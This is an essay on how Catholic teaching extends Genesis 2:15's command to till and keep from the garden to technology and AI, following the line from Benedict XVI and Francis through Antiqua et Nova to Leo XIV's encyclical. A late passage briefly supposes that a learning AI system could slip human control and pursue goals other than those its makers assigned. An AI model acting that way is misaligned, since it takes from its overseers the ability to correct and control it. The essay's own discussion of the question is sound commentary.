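# "Till and keep": Genesis 2:15 and the Vatican's teaching on human stewardship of AI

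## The command to till and keep, and its extension to technology

In Genesis, God puts the first human in a garden "to till it and keep it" (Genesis 2:15). Catholic teaching takes the two verbs as two tasks for everyone, to work the earth and to protect it. In recent years the Vatican has also applied the verse to technology. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican document on artificial intelligence, cites it in the first paragraph. Two Vatican departments, called dicasteries, issued the document together. One is responsible for doctrine, the other for culture and education.

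The two dicasteries cite Genesis 2:15 in the Note because it fits their view of what intelligence is for. Christians believe that God made humans in his image (Genesis 1:27). The Church bases human dignity on that belief, and Christian tradition counts intelligence as an essential part of the image. If intelligence is a gift from God, Genesis 2:15 gives it a purpose, which is to look after the created world through reason and technical skill. Engineers use that skill when they build an AI system, so the Note can apply the command to till and keep the garden to AI as well.

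A command about a garden plausibly covers ploughs and irrigation ditches, but less obviously covers tools in general. Benedict XVI made the wider claim in *Caritas in Veritate*, his 2009 letter on economic and human development, where he wrote that technology is a response to God's command to till and keep the land. The case for applying the verse to AI depends on that claim or something close to it.

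The documents differ in authority. *Gaudium et Spes* ranks highest because it is a constitution of an ecumenical council, a gathering of the world's bishops. The Second Vatican Council issued it in 1965. *Caritas in Veritate* also ranks high because it is an encyclical, a formal teaching letter from a pope. *Antiqua et Nova* ranks lower because it is a note from a Vatican department, even though Francis approved it in January 2025 and ordered its publication. Filipović, in *Antiqua et Nova Anthropology and Social Ethics for Our Technological Future*, describes it as a doctrinal note that sums up what popes and Vatican offices had already said about AI. *AI and the Vatican* points out that the doctrinal department has often used its notes to correct errors, but this one has a different purpose.

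The studies of the International Theological Commission rank below these. The Commission is a group of theologians who, as Zeale's *Vatican releases document on Christian anthropology and the future of humanity* explains, advise the doctrinal department. Its studies are expert advice. The members vote on a text, and the head of that department authorises its publication with the pope's approval. By this ranking, Benedict's sentence on technology has more authority than anything in the Note. But the Note's footnotes to its paragraphs on stewardship do not cite that sentence. They cite the Council, John Paul II, Francis and a study by the Commission, so any link between Benedict's sentence and the Note is the reader's inference.

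### Two commands in Genesis

Genesis contains two accounts of creation, each with its own command. In the first, God tells the man and the woman to fill the earth and subdue it, and to "have dominion" over the fish, the birds and every living thing that moves (Genesis 1:28). In the second, he forms the man from dust and sets him to work in the garden.

The Hebrew verbs in Genesis 1:28 and 2:15 differ greatly in tone. Genesis 1:28 uses *kabash*, to subdue, and *radah*, to rule, which biblical writers also use for conquered territory and for kings. Genesis 2:15 uses *abad* and *shamar*. *Abad* means to work or to serve, and it covers the labour of farmers, slaves and worshippers. When its object is the ground, it ordinarily means to cultivate, so it would be a stretch to read the verse as calling humans the garden's servants. *Shamar* means to guard or watch over, and the word for "keeper"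 in Cain's question about whether he is his brother's keeper (Genesis 4:9) comes from it.

The two verbs appear together again in Numbers 3:7-8, which describes the Levites' duties to serve at Israel's sanctuary and guard it. The pair can thus describe a charge held on someone else's behalf. At the end of the garden story, God sends the man out to till (*abad*) the ground (Genesis 3:23), but the text no longer mentions his keeping anything. In the next verse, the cherubim guard (*shamar*) the way to the tree of life.

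### White's charge and the Catholic reply

In 1967 Lynn White Jr., an American historian of medieval technology, published the essay "The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis" in the journal *Science*. White blamed Western Christianity for much of the damage that modern societies had done to nature. He argued that Christianity had driven out the older belief that spirits lived in trees and springs, and had taught that God made the physical world for human benefit, which allowed people to exploit nature without scruple. He thought that modern science and technology had grown out of the same outlook, and doubted that more of either would repair the harm while that outlook lasted.

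One of White's examples was the heavy plough of northern Europe, which cut deep into the soil. He believed it changed farmers from belonging to the land to exploiting it. In the language of Genesis 2:15, his complaint is that Christians tilled the land without keeping it.

The International Theological Commission addressed the charge, without naming White, in *Communion and Stewardship* (Holy See, 2004). The theologians attributed it to a profound misunderstanding of Christian teaching and quoted John Paul II's remark that human lordship over creation is "not absolute, but ministerial". They conceded only that a misreading of the teaching may have led some people to treat nature recklessly.

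Eleven years later, Francis conceded more in *Laudato Si’*, his encyclical on the environment. He too leaves White unnamed, but he directly states the charge that the grant of dominion in Genesis encouraged people to exploit nature without restraint. He replies that the Church does not read the Bible that way, but he admits that Christians "have at times incorrectly interpreted the Scriptures" and says they must now reject the idea that dominion justifies absolute domination over other creatures.

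He corrects this by reading the first command in light of the second. He defines tilling as "cultivating, ploughing or working", and keeping as "caring, protecting, overseeing and preserving". From these he concludes that a community may take from the earth what it needs to live, but must protect the earth so that later generations find it fruitful. He also cites Leviticus 25:23, where God forbids Israel to sell the land for ever because the land is his. Catholic writers call this stewardship, meaning that humans hold dominion in trust under God and answer to him for it, but do not own the earth.

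Francis also explains why people have not lived by this command. He writes that human life rests on three relationships, with God, with neighbours and with the earth, and that all three broke when humans presumed to take God's place. In his account, this break distorted the mandate to have dominion and to till and keep. Both commands can therefore be corrupted, and quoting the gentler verse does not by itself prevent its abuse.

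Francis's reply is a reasonable reading of Genesis, though the two commands come from separate accounts and nothing in the text explicitly makes the second govern the first. The Leviticus passage arguably supports him better than the garden passage does, since it explicitly denies absolute ownership. The reply is weaker as an answer to White, because White made a historical claim about what a belief had led people to do, and Francis answers with a claim about what the text means. Both claims can be true, since if Christians misread the verse for centuries, the misreading could have had the effects White described. Francis does not say how common the misreading was or how long it lasted.

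### Technology before Benedict

Catholic teaching had already connected technology with God's commands in Genesis, mostly with the command to have dominion. In *Gaudium et Spes* 33, the Council observed that people had used science and technology to extend their mastery over nearly the whole of nature, and asked what this activity was for. In section 34, it taught that God commanded humans to conquer the earth and to rule the world "in justice and holiness", and warned that responsibility widens as human power grows.

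In the encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II distinguished two sides of work, a distinction Benedict later built on. The objective side (section 5) is what people do and make, including technology. The subjective side (section 6) is the person who does the work. John Paul II put the person first, writing that work is "for man" and man is not "for work". The biblical text he discusses in these sections is the command to subdue the earth.

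*Communion and Stewardship* went furthest in explaining what kind of rule this is. In paragraph 57, it says that humans share in God's own government of the visible world, and that their rule is called stewardship because it is only a share in his. Two paragraphs later, it says that people exercise this stewardship through science, technology and art. Its model is the steward of the Gospel parables, in which a master leaves his goods with servants and returns to ask what they have done with them. Such a steward may develop what he holds, even with "a certain bold inventiveness", but he has to give an account, and God will judge the means he used. The document adds that what is technically possible is not necessarily reasonable or ethical.

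This idea is more active than the word "steward" suggests to most English speakers, who may think of a caretaker, someone who tries to hand things back unchanged. In the parable, the master condemns the servant who does this by burying the money entrusted to him.

In *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), John Paul II used Genesis 2:15 to teach responsibility for the natural environment. These texts therefore link technology to the command to subdue and rule, and the environment to the command to till and keep. Benedict XVI later applied the command to till and keep to technology too.

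### From land to tools in *Caritas in Veritate*

Benedict XVI extended the command to technology in one dense paragraph, section 69. He begins with technology's power to let people exercise dominion over matter, reduce risks, save labour and improve the conditions of life. He adds, citing Paul VI, that a human spirit less bound to created things turns more easily to the worship of its Creator.

He then writes that technology is the objective side of human action, citing *Laborem Exercens* 5 in a footnote, and that its origin and reason for existing lie in the worker. People recognise themselves in what they make. A device shows what its makers hoped for and which material limits they were trying to overcome, so technology is "never merely technology".

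He then brings in the verse, saying that technology "in this sense", as the expression of a human worker, is a response to the command to till and keep the land. Technology must therefore strengthen what he calls the covenant between human beings and the environment, and that covenant should mirror God's creative love.

Benedict extends the command from land to tools by appealing to the worker. God commanded humans to till, and technology is human work in its outward, made form, so people who make and use technology are responding to the command. This reasoning depends on a premise that Benedict leaves unstated, that tilling stands for human work in general. If it does, the command covers a loom or a satellite as well as a hoe; otherwise, the verse is only about farming.

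Genesis does not connect tilling the garden with technology. It places the first city and the first worker in bronze and iron in the family of Cain (Genesis 4:17-22), but neither condemns their work nor links it to the garden. There is some case for extending the command to technology, since the man in Genesis 2 has no trade and no neighbours, and tilling is nearly all the work there is. But the premise comes from the Church's teaching about work. Readers who already accept John Paul II's theology of work will find the extension natural, while those who do not share that teaching will not find it in the verse.

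Even with the premise granted, the argument supports only half of the command. If making things is a kind of work, then technology can be a kind of tilling, but it does not follow that technology is also a kind of keeping. A machine that strips a hillside is as much the work of human hands as one that replants it. Benedict describes technology as a response to both verbs, but he seems aware of this gap, because he presents protection as a demand when he says that technology *must* serve the covenant.

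The change of object causes a further problem. In section 48 of the same encyclical, Benedict XVI says people can know what good tilling and keeping are because God has given nature an inbuilt order, a kind of "grammar", from which they draw the principles they need. This works tolerably well for land. Soil can be exhausted and rivers can run dry, and a farmer who ignores such facts eventually sees the consequences. It also works for technology applied to land, as in section 50, where Benedict speaks of cultivating nature in new ways with advanced technologies so that it can feed the world's population.

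The command to till and keep works less well as a guide when the thing people tend is itself artificial. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) argues, without connecting this to Genesis 2:15, that as plastic, steel, concrete and engineered organisms spread through daily life, technical potential replaces nature's laws and limits in directing development. Nature then weakens as a standard for action. If this is right, the further a technology moves from the land, the less the land can teach people about how to till and keep that technology. Benedict would answer that human nature is also a standard, since he calls it "normative for culture" in section 48. That may well be so, but guidance would then come from a theory of the human person, which people disagree about more than they do about how to care for land.

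The argument supports a more modest conclusion than Benedict's sentence suggests. For someone who accepts the Church's account of work, technology can be a way of tilling, and whoever makes it has a duty to keep as well as till. But people do not obey the command merely by making a technology.

### "How" without "why"

Benedict opens section 70 by warning that technology can come to seem self-sufficient when people focus too much on "how" questions and too little on the many "why" questions behind what they do. They can then mistake technology for proof of absolute freedom, by which he means a freedom that ignores the limits inherent in things.

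Benedict XVI traces both the value and the danger of technology to human freedom. Section 69 calls technology a deeply human reality because it expresses that freedom, and section 70 warns that people misuse the same freedom when they forget that they are accountable to anything beyond themselves. He describes this error spreading from individuals to the culture, as people begin to treat whatever is possible as true and to judge by efficiency and usefulness alone. In the end they would make every decision from within a technical outlook, unable to discover any meaning that they had not produced themselves. Francis later called a similar habit of mind the "technocratic paradigm".

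Benedict's remedy is moral rather than technical. He says that even people who work through satellites or remote electronic impulses are performing human acts, for which they remain responsible. In his view, their freedom is genuine when they respond to the fascination of technology with morally responsible decisions. He therefore asks for education in the ethical use of technology. The International Theological Commission summarizes Benedict as teaching both that technological progress corresponds to a true vocation from God and that it can tempt people to think they create themselves.

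As a test for particular machines, "why" is less exact than it sounds. An engineer can nearly always give a reason for building something, and Benedict plainly does not mean that any reason will do. In section 75, he names in vitro fertilisation, embryo research and the possible manufacture of clones and human hybrids as the clearest expression of technology's supremacy. A doctor who offers in vitro fertilisation can answer that a couple wants a child, but Benedict still rejects the practice because it treats the origin of life as something within human control. When he asks "why", he is asking whether an action fits his existing account of what human beings are.

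Sympathetic readers regard this as the strength of the passage. *Pope Benedict XVI and Technology*, a commentary in the American religious journal First Things, argues that Benedict treats technology as a real dimension of human freedom and a way to pursue the human wish for "being more". The mistake, on this reading, is to slide from there to the possibility of "being anything", as though people had made themselves out of nothing. Schindler (2010), in *The Anthropological Vision of Caritas in Veritate*, argues more theologically that technology always carries some view of how people relate to God and one another, so it has to fit within the covenant with God and an understanding of creation as a gift that humans did not produce. He suggests that people first learn this in the family, where they care for members who are weak and of no use to them.

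The critical reading nearest to this point is a 2010 article in *Theological Studies* by the theologian Maura Ryan, which Schindler summarises. She accepts much of the encyclical's criticism of liberal ideas of rights and freedom, but finds it too narrow in rejecting medically assisted reproduction, contraception and same-sex marriage outright. She is also dissatisfied with how Benedict ties respect for the environment to respect for a given human nature. She asks him to recognise that people around the world dispute what is "truly human", and to state the truth about man with more humility.

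Ryan writes about reproduction and the position of women, and her objection bears only indirectly on the claim that technology answers Genesis 2:15. If the "why" question depends on a settled view of human nature, people who dispute that view will classify technologies differently, even when they all accept the command. Schindler replies that Benedict is relying on John Paul II's teaching that the body is itself "an order of love", and that Ryan must first argue for the different idea of the body that her criticisms imply. His demand is fair, but in making it he concedes that the verse cannot settle the dispute. Ryan and Benedict could agree that humans must till and keep what God has given, and still disagree about whether a fertility clinic does so.

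## How Antiqua et Nova applies the command to AI

Vatican bodies had followed artificial intelligence for more than forty years before publishing a document on it as long as *Antiqua et Nova*, according to Catholic News Service's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*. Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, who headed the doctrinal and culture departments, signed the Note. Francis approved it on 14 January 2025, and the Vatican released it on 28 January, the feast of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, whose account of the intellect the Note uses. Catholic World Report's *AI, the Technocratic Paradigm, and Integral Human Fulfillment* treats the Note as expressing Francis's own worries about technology. The footnotes cite him far more often than any other pope, which supports that reading.

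The dicasteries wrote mainly for people who hand on the faith, including parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. They also wrote for anyone who thinks technology should serve people and the common good, meaning the social conditions that let groups and individuals reach their fulfilment. About a quarter of the 117 paragraphs discuss what intelligence is, before the advice on particular uses of AI. The title, "ancient and new", adapts a saying of Jesus in Matthew 13:52 that puts the new first. Filipović points out that the dicasteries reverse the order, starting from tradition and looking at the new technology through it.

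### From intelligence to responsibility

*Antiqua et Nova* starts from the idea that intelligence is a gift for looking after the created world. In paragraph 2, it quotes the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, which describes humans as collaborating with God "in perfecting the visible creation". On this view, the world is unfinished and human skill helps improve it.

Antiqua et Nova returns to the verse in paragraph 25, after a long account of human intelligence as bodily, social and drawn to truth. It says that people live out the image of God by "keeping" and "tilling" creation, which means using their intelligence and skills to care for it and develop it as God intends. A footnote gives an example of intelligence at work in stewardship from Genesis 2:19, where God brings the animals to the man to see what he will call them. Naming is mental work, so the man's job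 in the garden includes more than physical labor. Sorting things into kinds is also a task that people now give to AI.

*Antiqua et Nova* discusses what AI is in paragraphs 7-12, before its account of human intelligence. It quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who in the 1950s defined the goal of AI as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. It objects that this definition measures outputs and ignores what produces them. In its view, human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, a history and relationships. Paragraphs 30-35 conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence and should not be seen as an artificial form of it.

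Whether AI is a form of human intelligence or a product of it matters for the verse, though the dicasteries do not say so. If AI were a form of human intelligence, someone could ask whether it shares in the image of God and therefore in the command. As a product, it is a tool people can use to carry out the command.

*Antiqua et Nova* supports this conclusion partly with claims that could soon be outdated, such as the statement that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. It makes a stronger claim in a footnote, that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent would only be performing functions. With that claim, the conclusion no longer depends on the current limits of AI, but it becomes a philosophical one that no test of a machine could settle.

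Paragraph 36 of Antiqua et Nova asks how AI fits into God's plan. The document answers that research and technical skill are part of the human collaboration with God it describes at the start, and that their results are gifts from God. It adds that technical work is not neutral, because a product reflects the worldview of the people who develop, own, use and regulate it. It also says that AI, like any product of human creativity, can serve good or bad ends. Paragraph 42 reconciles these two points by asking people to judge an application's ends, its means and the view of the human person built into it.

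Antiqua et Nova keeps responsibility with humans. Paragraph 39 states that only a human is a moral agent, someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. The document notes that AI makes responsibility harder to assign, because people often cannot follow how a deep neural network, a system of many layers that learns from data, reached its result. It therefore requires accountability at every stage of a decision. Developers and managers are responsible first, but users share responsibility because they answer for the power they have delegated. The document applies this most strictly in medicine and war. Doctors should never delegate treatment decisions to AI, and no machine should ever choose to kill a human being.

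### A ground for other rules

Antiqua et Nova cites Genesis 2:15 only in paragraphs 1 and 25, both times to explain what human intelligence is for. Its judgements about particular uses of AI rest mainly on human dignity and the common good, and do not depend on the verse. It condemns using AI to deceive people, and warns that "social scoring", which rates people by their behaviour or history, can deny them the chance to change.

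The verse is therefore better understood as a basis for other rules than as a rule itself. It explains why the Church welcomes technical work. The command to till makes building part of what humans are for, whereas dignity gives people reasons to restrain a technology but few to build one. Antiqua et Nova includes this idea in its tests through the word "vocation". Paragraph 25 makes tilling and keeping part of the human vocation, and the test in paragraph 110 is whether a use of AI promotes that vocation, human dignity and the common good.

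The command to keep the earth also covers nature itself, which the other two standards, human dignity and the common good, cover poorly. Those standards concern people, so they protect a river chiefly because people need it. In paragraph 97, *Antiqua et Nova* says that the value of created things goes beyond their usefulness and calls for a fully human "stewardship of the earth". The verse comes closest to working as a rule here, although the paragraph does not cite it.

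### Benedict's sentence and the Note's footnotes

Three of the Note's 215 footnotes cite *Caritas in Veritate*, but none cites section 69, where Benedict XVI called technology a response to the command to till and keep. Footnote 42 cites sections 2-4, through a quotation from Francis, on the link between charity and truth. Footnote 77 cites section 23 to support the statement that not every technical advance is real progress. Footnote 192, in a passage on weapons, cites section 51, where Benedict says that the Church must defend earth, water and air but "above all protect mankind from self-destruction".

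Paragraph 48 of *Antiqua et Nova* comes closest to Benedict's statement that technology is a response to God's command. *Antiqua et Nova* says that AI, like technology in general, can be part of how people consciously and responsibly respond to their calling to do good, and adds that human intelligence must direct technology. This wording is more careful than Benedict's because it does not suggest that people obey God merely by making something.

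Francis is a more likely source for the way the Note uses the verse. In section 124 of *Laudato Si’*, he writes that God put humans in the garden to make it fruitful as well as to preserve it, and that prudent development is the best way of caring for it. He supports this with two verses from Sirach 38, a chapter on physicians and craftsmen. *Antiqua et Nova* also pairs Genesis 2:15 with a verse from Sirach 38, in its opening paragraphs and in paragraph 25. Like Benedict, Francis connects the garden to technology through work. In section 125, he says that a correct understanding of work must cover any activity that changes existing reality, including "the design of a technological development".

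*Antiqua et Nova* does cite these sections of *Laudato Si’*, but in a footnote about AI taking skills and independence away from workers. Francis's influence on paragraph 25 is therefore also an inference, though a better supported one.

The Note is also indirectly linked to Benedict. As Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, he permitted the publication of *Communion and Stewardship*, which the dicasteries cite when they describe the human role in creation. Section 69 and the Note also both cite section 5 of John Paul II's *Laborem Exercens*. The texts therefore share a tradition, but this is not evidence that the dicasteries had Benedict's sentence in mind.

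### Ways to fail as a steward

The dicasteries explicitly contrast stewardship with the technocratic paradigm, Francis's name for the habit of treating the world as material to control and every problem as technical. In paragraph 97, they reject its drive to extract everything possible from the world. They also reject the "myth of progress", the belief that new technology will solve ecological problems without any ethical change. Both attitudes follow the command in Genesis 2:15 to till but neglect the command to keep.

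*Antiqua et Nova* warns that an employer who cares only about efficiency will come to see people as a cost to cut, and that a hospital may use AI to ration treatment mainly by economic measures. Francis had similarly warned in *Laudato Si’* that a purely technical remedy for each environmental problem separates things that are connected. But he thought people could escape this way of thinking, and gave the example of small producers' cooperatives that choose less polluting methods.

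In section 110 of *Laudato Si’*, Francis complains that specialists lose sight of the whole, and says that complex problems need more than one perspective. AI could make this habit of mind better or worse, and *Antiqua et Nova* quotes the section in support of both possibilities. In paragraph 30, it says AI can help experts from different fields work together on such problems. In paragraph 32, it says people who rely on AI alone to interpret the world may lose sight of the whole. Both effects are plausible, and which one prevails will depend on whether the experts keep thinking for themselves.

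The remaining dangers, such as loss of control, fit the idea of stewardship well, though the dicasteries do not describe them in those terms. In paragraph 45, they say that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned, but that human control may diminish as the systems become better at learning independently. In terms of the Gospel parables, people who hand decisions to AI are like servants who delegate their work but must still account to the master for his goods. They can hardly do so if they do not understand what the system did and could not have stopped it.

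Antiqua et Nova holds that people remain responsible for the power they delegate. This works well when someone chooses to delegate and could have refused, but less well for a patient or employee who never had the choice. It also assumes that a system keeps to the goals its makers gave it. If a system came to pursue other goals, its makers would still be responsible for having built and released it, but holding them responsible would not restore control. Antiqua et Nova raises the question of how to ensure that AI serves people and calls for regulation and for trustworthy, transparent systems, but it does not explain how engineers could keep control of a system that learns.

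In its section on war, Antiqua et Nova discusses existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. It reasons that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It says the danger "demands serious attention" but considers misuse by malicious people a more immediate concern. This leaves a gap between the section on war and paragraph 45, which describes a loss of control that needs neither a weapon nor a malicious user. The Note then quotes John Paul II's warning that humanity can turn the world into a garden or reduce it to rubble. The image recalls Genesis 2, though the Note does not make the connection, and reducing the world to rubble would be the most complete failure to keep what God entrusted to humans.

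Idolatry is a different failure of stewardship, because it concerns whom the steward serves rather than how he treats the goods. Antiqua et Nova warns in paragraphs 104-106 that some people are tempted to seek meaning or fulfilment from AI that only God can give. It says AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI at least gives the illusion of speaking. It argues that people who worship AI are in fact worshipping humanity, and end up enslaved to their own work. A steward answers to someone above him, so people who put their own product in that place answer only to themselves.

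### A data centre as a test case

Antiqua et Nova describes AI's environmental benefits and harms in paragraphs 95-97, without giving figures. The benefits include forecasts of extreme weather, support for sustainable farming and better use of energy. The harms are the large amounts of electricity and water that AI consumes and the resulting carbon emissions. The document adds that words like "the cloud" make people forget the machines and cables behind AI.

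In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. It projects that they will use about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of global demand. These totals include data centres that do work other than AI, but consumption by those focused on AI grew by 50% in 2025. The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

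The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could also save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, equal to 3% of the energy that final users consume worldwide. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects all data centres to use in 2030, though the comparison is rough because the savings cover all kinds of energy and the years differ. The savings depend on companies adopting the technology, and energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier. The agency also estimates that economic growth driven by AI could raise world energy demand by 1-4% in 2035, which might cancel much of the savings.

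Suppose a company wants to build a 100-megawatt AI data centre in a dry region. According to the IEA, it would use as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. The company plans to burn gas on site because a grid connection would take too long. It will sell some of its computing power to weather forecasters and most of it to firms that generate video.

The command to till gives the company no reason to abandon the project, and the forecasting could help people protect lives and land. The command to keep requires the company to find out, before it builds, how the centre would affect the water supply and the air. The company also cannot excuse the damage by saying AI will save energy elsewhere. If AI helps a factory in another country use less fuel, that is a real benefit, but a centre that mostly generates video has not produced it.

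Benedict XVI gives a more exact test in section 50 of *Caritas in Veritate*. He says that those who use up shared environmental resources should openly bear the full economic and social costs, without passing them to other peoples or future generations. Francis repeats this in *Laudato Si’*. By that standard, the company should publish its water use and emissions and pay for the harm they cause. It should also pay for any new power lines or generating capacity the centre requires, so that its neighbours do not pay for them through their electricity bills. The IEA notes that a new data centre can raise or lower electricity prices depending on local supply, and that policymakers decide how to share the costs.

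The company could pay the full cost and still be wrong to build. Francis also says that some parts of the world should accept lower growth so that others can grow, and that balancing the protection of nature against financial gain is not enough. Neither he nor the dicasteries say how much water a data centre may take from a dry region, or whether generating video justifies taking it. The company and its regulators would need to know how quickly the groundwater refills and how long it would take to get a cleaner power supply. *Communion and Stewardship* acknowledges that theology cannot provide a "technical recipe" for the ecological crisis.

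On who should decide, the dicasteries appeal to subsidiarity, the principle that higher authorities should not take over what individuals, families and local bodies can do for themselves. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that communities in Johor, Malaysia, one of the world's largest data-centre hubs, protested in February 2026 against the amount of water that AI infrastructure uses. For the imagined data centre, subsidiarity would favour giving the residents who share its water supply a real part in the decision, alongside the government that regulates it.

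## What Leo XIV's encyclical keeps and changes

Francis died in April 2025, three months after approving the Note, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV in May. The new pope said he chose his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) dealt with workers and owners in the first industrial revolution. The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’* (2026) quotes Leo XIV as saying that the Church now offers its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI. Commentators therefore expected AI to be the subject of his first major document.

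The Holy See Press Office (2026) announced *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical "on Safeguarding the Human Person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo dated it 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican released it on 25 May. As an encyclical, it has more authority than the Note and the same kind of authority as *Caritas in Veritate* and *Laudato Si’*. According to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person. The other speakers included Christopher Olah, an atheist and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

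### Two building projects

Leo XIV (2026) opens *Magnifica Humanitas* with a choice between building "a new Tower of Babel" and a different kind of city. He explains the two images in sections 7-10 and returns to them in section 90. Neither image comes from the Garden of Eden, and he does not cite Genesis 2:15 in the first 98 of the encyclical's 245 sections.

Section 4 of Leo's encyclical quotes the paragraph of *Caritas in Veritate* in which Benedict XVI used Genesis 2:15 (section 69), but leaves out the sentence about tilling and keeping, which First Things reproduces. It is easier to prove that Leo drew on Benedict than that the Note did. The omission is not evidence that Leo disagrees with the sentence, because a pope who quotes a predecessor takes what he needs. But anyone who wants to call AI a response to Genesis 2:15 still has to rely on Benedict.

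In the story of Babel (Genesis 11:1-9), people who share one language settle on a plain, bake bricks, and begin building a city with a tower meant to reach the heavens. They want to make a name for themselves and to stay together. God confuses their language and scatters them, and they leave the city unfinished.

The other image comes from the book of Nehemiah, set in the fifth century BC, after the Jews' exile in Babylon. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, heard that Jerusalem's walls were in ruins and got the king's permission to rebuild them. He inspected the damage by night before telling anyone his plan. Chapter 3 lists who repaired each stretch of wall, including priests, goldsmiths, perfumers, merchants, and a local ruler with his daughters. Many of them worked opposite their own houses. The chapter also mentions that the nobles of Tekoa refused to help. The builders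 finished in 52 days.

In its official summary, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, a Vatican department, explains the contrast as a choice between building a civilisation with technology and progress as its only principles and putting human dignity at the centre, with technical progress as an instrument. Both projects had many builders, but they differ in their purpose and in whether the individual builders count. Genesis names none of the builders of Babel, although they wanted to make a name for themselves, while Nehemiah lists dozens of builders by name.

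A city is in some ways a better image for AI than a garden. In Genesis 2, God plants the garden before he puts the man in it, so the man begins with something good that he did not make. A wall is entirely artificial, so the image avoids the problem of extending Benedict's argument from land to artificial things. Builders can ask whom a wall protects and who shares in the work without looking to the land for guidance.

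The Babel story also gives an example of a project that God stops, which Genesis 2:15 does not. The man in the garden might till badly, but nothing in the verse suggests that he should ever leave any ground untilled, so a company deciding whether to build an AI system at all can learn more from Babel than from the garden.

In Genesis 2:15 one man receives the whole task, but in the rebuilding of Jerusalem each family repairs its own stretch of the wall, and a gap in any stretch endangers the whole city. Work on AI is similarly divided among people who collect data, train the model, sell it, or install it in a hospital. The Note had already asked for accountability at every stage, and Nehemiah's list of who repaired each stretch is a good illustration of what that would look like.

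Nehemiah 5 makes the book even more suitable for an encyclical in the tradition of *Rerum Novarum*, because it shows that a common building project can be unjust to the people who carry it out. During the rebuilding, poor families complain that they have mortgaged their fields and sold their children into slavery to buy food and pay taxes. Nehemiah makes the wealthy lenders return the land and stop charging interest, and he refuses the food allowance due to him as governor.

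The image of the wall has drawbacks. Walls keep people out, and Nehemiah tells his opponents that they have no share in Jerusalem (2:20). Leo addresses the whole "human family", so his readers have to focus more on people building the wall together than on whom it excludes. City walls also have little to do with animals or rivers, which the command to keep the garden covers directly. AsiaNews (2026) reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the development department, raised the "ecological question" at the presentation.

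### What remains of tilling and keeping

In section 20, Leo XIV keeps the substance of the two tasks by teaching that creation's goodness is something to preserve, cultivate and fulfil. "Preserve" and "cultivate" correspond closely to keeping and tilling, and "fulfil" recalls the Catechism's phrase "perfecting the visible creation". Leo does not cite Genesis 2:15 there, so the correspondence is an interpretation, though it is easy to defend.

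The encyclical's Italian text is closer to Genesis 2:15 than the English. *L'enciclica Magnifica Humanitas e il giurista laico*, a commentary in the Italian legal journal Giustizia Insieme, discusses Leo's use of the word *custodia*, meaning care or safekeeping. The Italian bishops' translation of the verse uses the related verb *custodire* for "keep", so *custodia* may remind an Italian Catholic of the garden. The encyclical changes what people are to keep, from the garden in Genesis to the human person in its subtitle.

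Leo also extends to digital goods some ideas that Catholic teaching first applied to land. In section 67, he counts algorithms and data among the goods meant for everyone. This follows the principle of the universal destination of goods, which holds that God gave the earth to the whole human race, so private owners have real rights but must use their property in ways that also serve others. John Paul II had already begun to extend the principle beyond land in *Centesimus Annus* (1991). In section 31 he based it on God's gift of the earth, citing the command to subdue it, and in section 32 he wrote that another kind of ownership was becoming as important as land, "the possession of know-how, technology and skill".

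The principle applies differently to data than to land, because two companies can train models on the same data without using it up. Scarcity is therefore a weaker reason for sharing data than for sharing land. A better reason is that the data comes from what a great many people have written, drawn and recorded.

Something can also be meant for everyone without being open to everyone. Patients' medical records may help researchers find a treatment that should benefit all, but the patients still have a right to privacy. Similarly, if a company publishes a powerful AI model for anyone to download, a small hospital can use it for free, but an attacker can also use it against the hospital's computers. The principle requires people to share the benefits of AI widely, but does not determine whether open release is the best way to do it.

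In section 76, Leo XIV speaks of a "digital ecosystem" that people can preserve or exploit. This is recognisably the choice Francis described for the earth, but the comparison is harder to apply. Ecologists can often describe a healthy lake, partly because lakes existed before people polluted them, but the internet has no natural state to use as a reference. A critic who says that someone is exploiting it therefore has to show what the exploitation does to people. The encyclical's fourth chapter offers standards for this in its discussion of truth, work and freedom. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development summarises the chapter's concerns as manipulated information, work that loses its human value when efficiency becomes the main criterion, and digital dependence that involves gathering massive amounts of data.

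### Which humans are the stewards

Catholic writers usually call humanity as a whole the steward of creation. Leo XIV makes it harder to call humanity the steward of AI, because he observes in section 5 that private companies direct the technology. He returns to their power in sections 71-72 and 95. Most people use these companies' products and supply much of the data, but do not decide what the companies build.

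The worry about concentrated power is older than the encyclical. In section 104 of *Laudato Si’*, Francis wrote that technology had given people with knowledge and money "an impressive dominance over the whole of humanity". The Note warned in paragraph 53 that a few companies hold most of the power over mainstream AI applications. Leo gives the point more weight by placing it in his introduction, before either biblical image.

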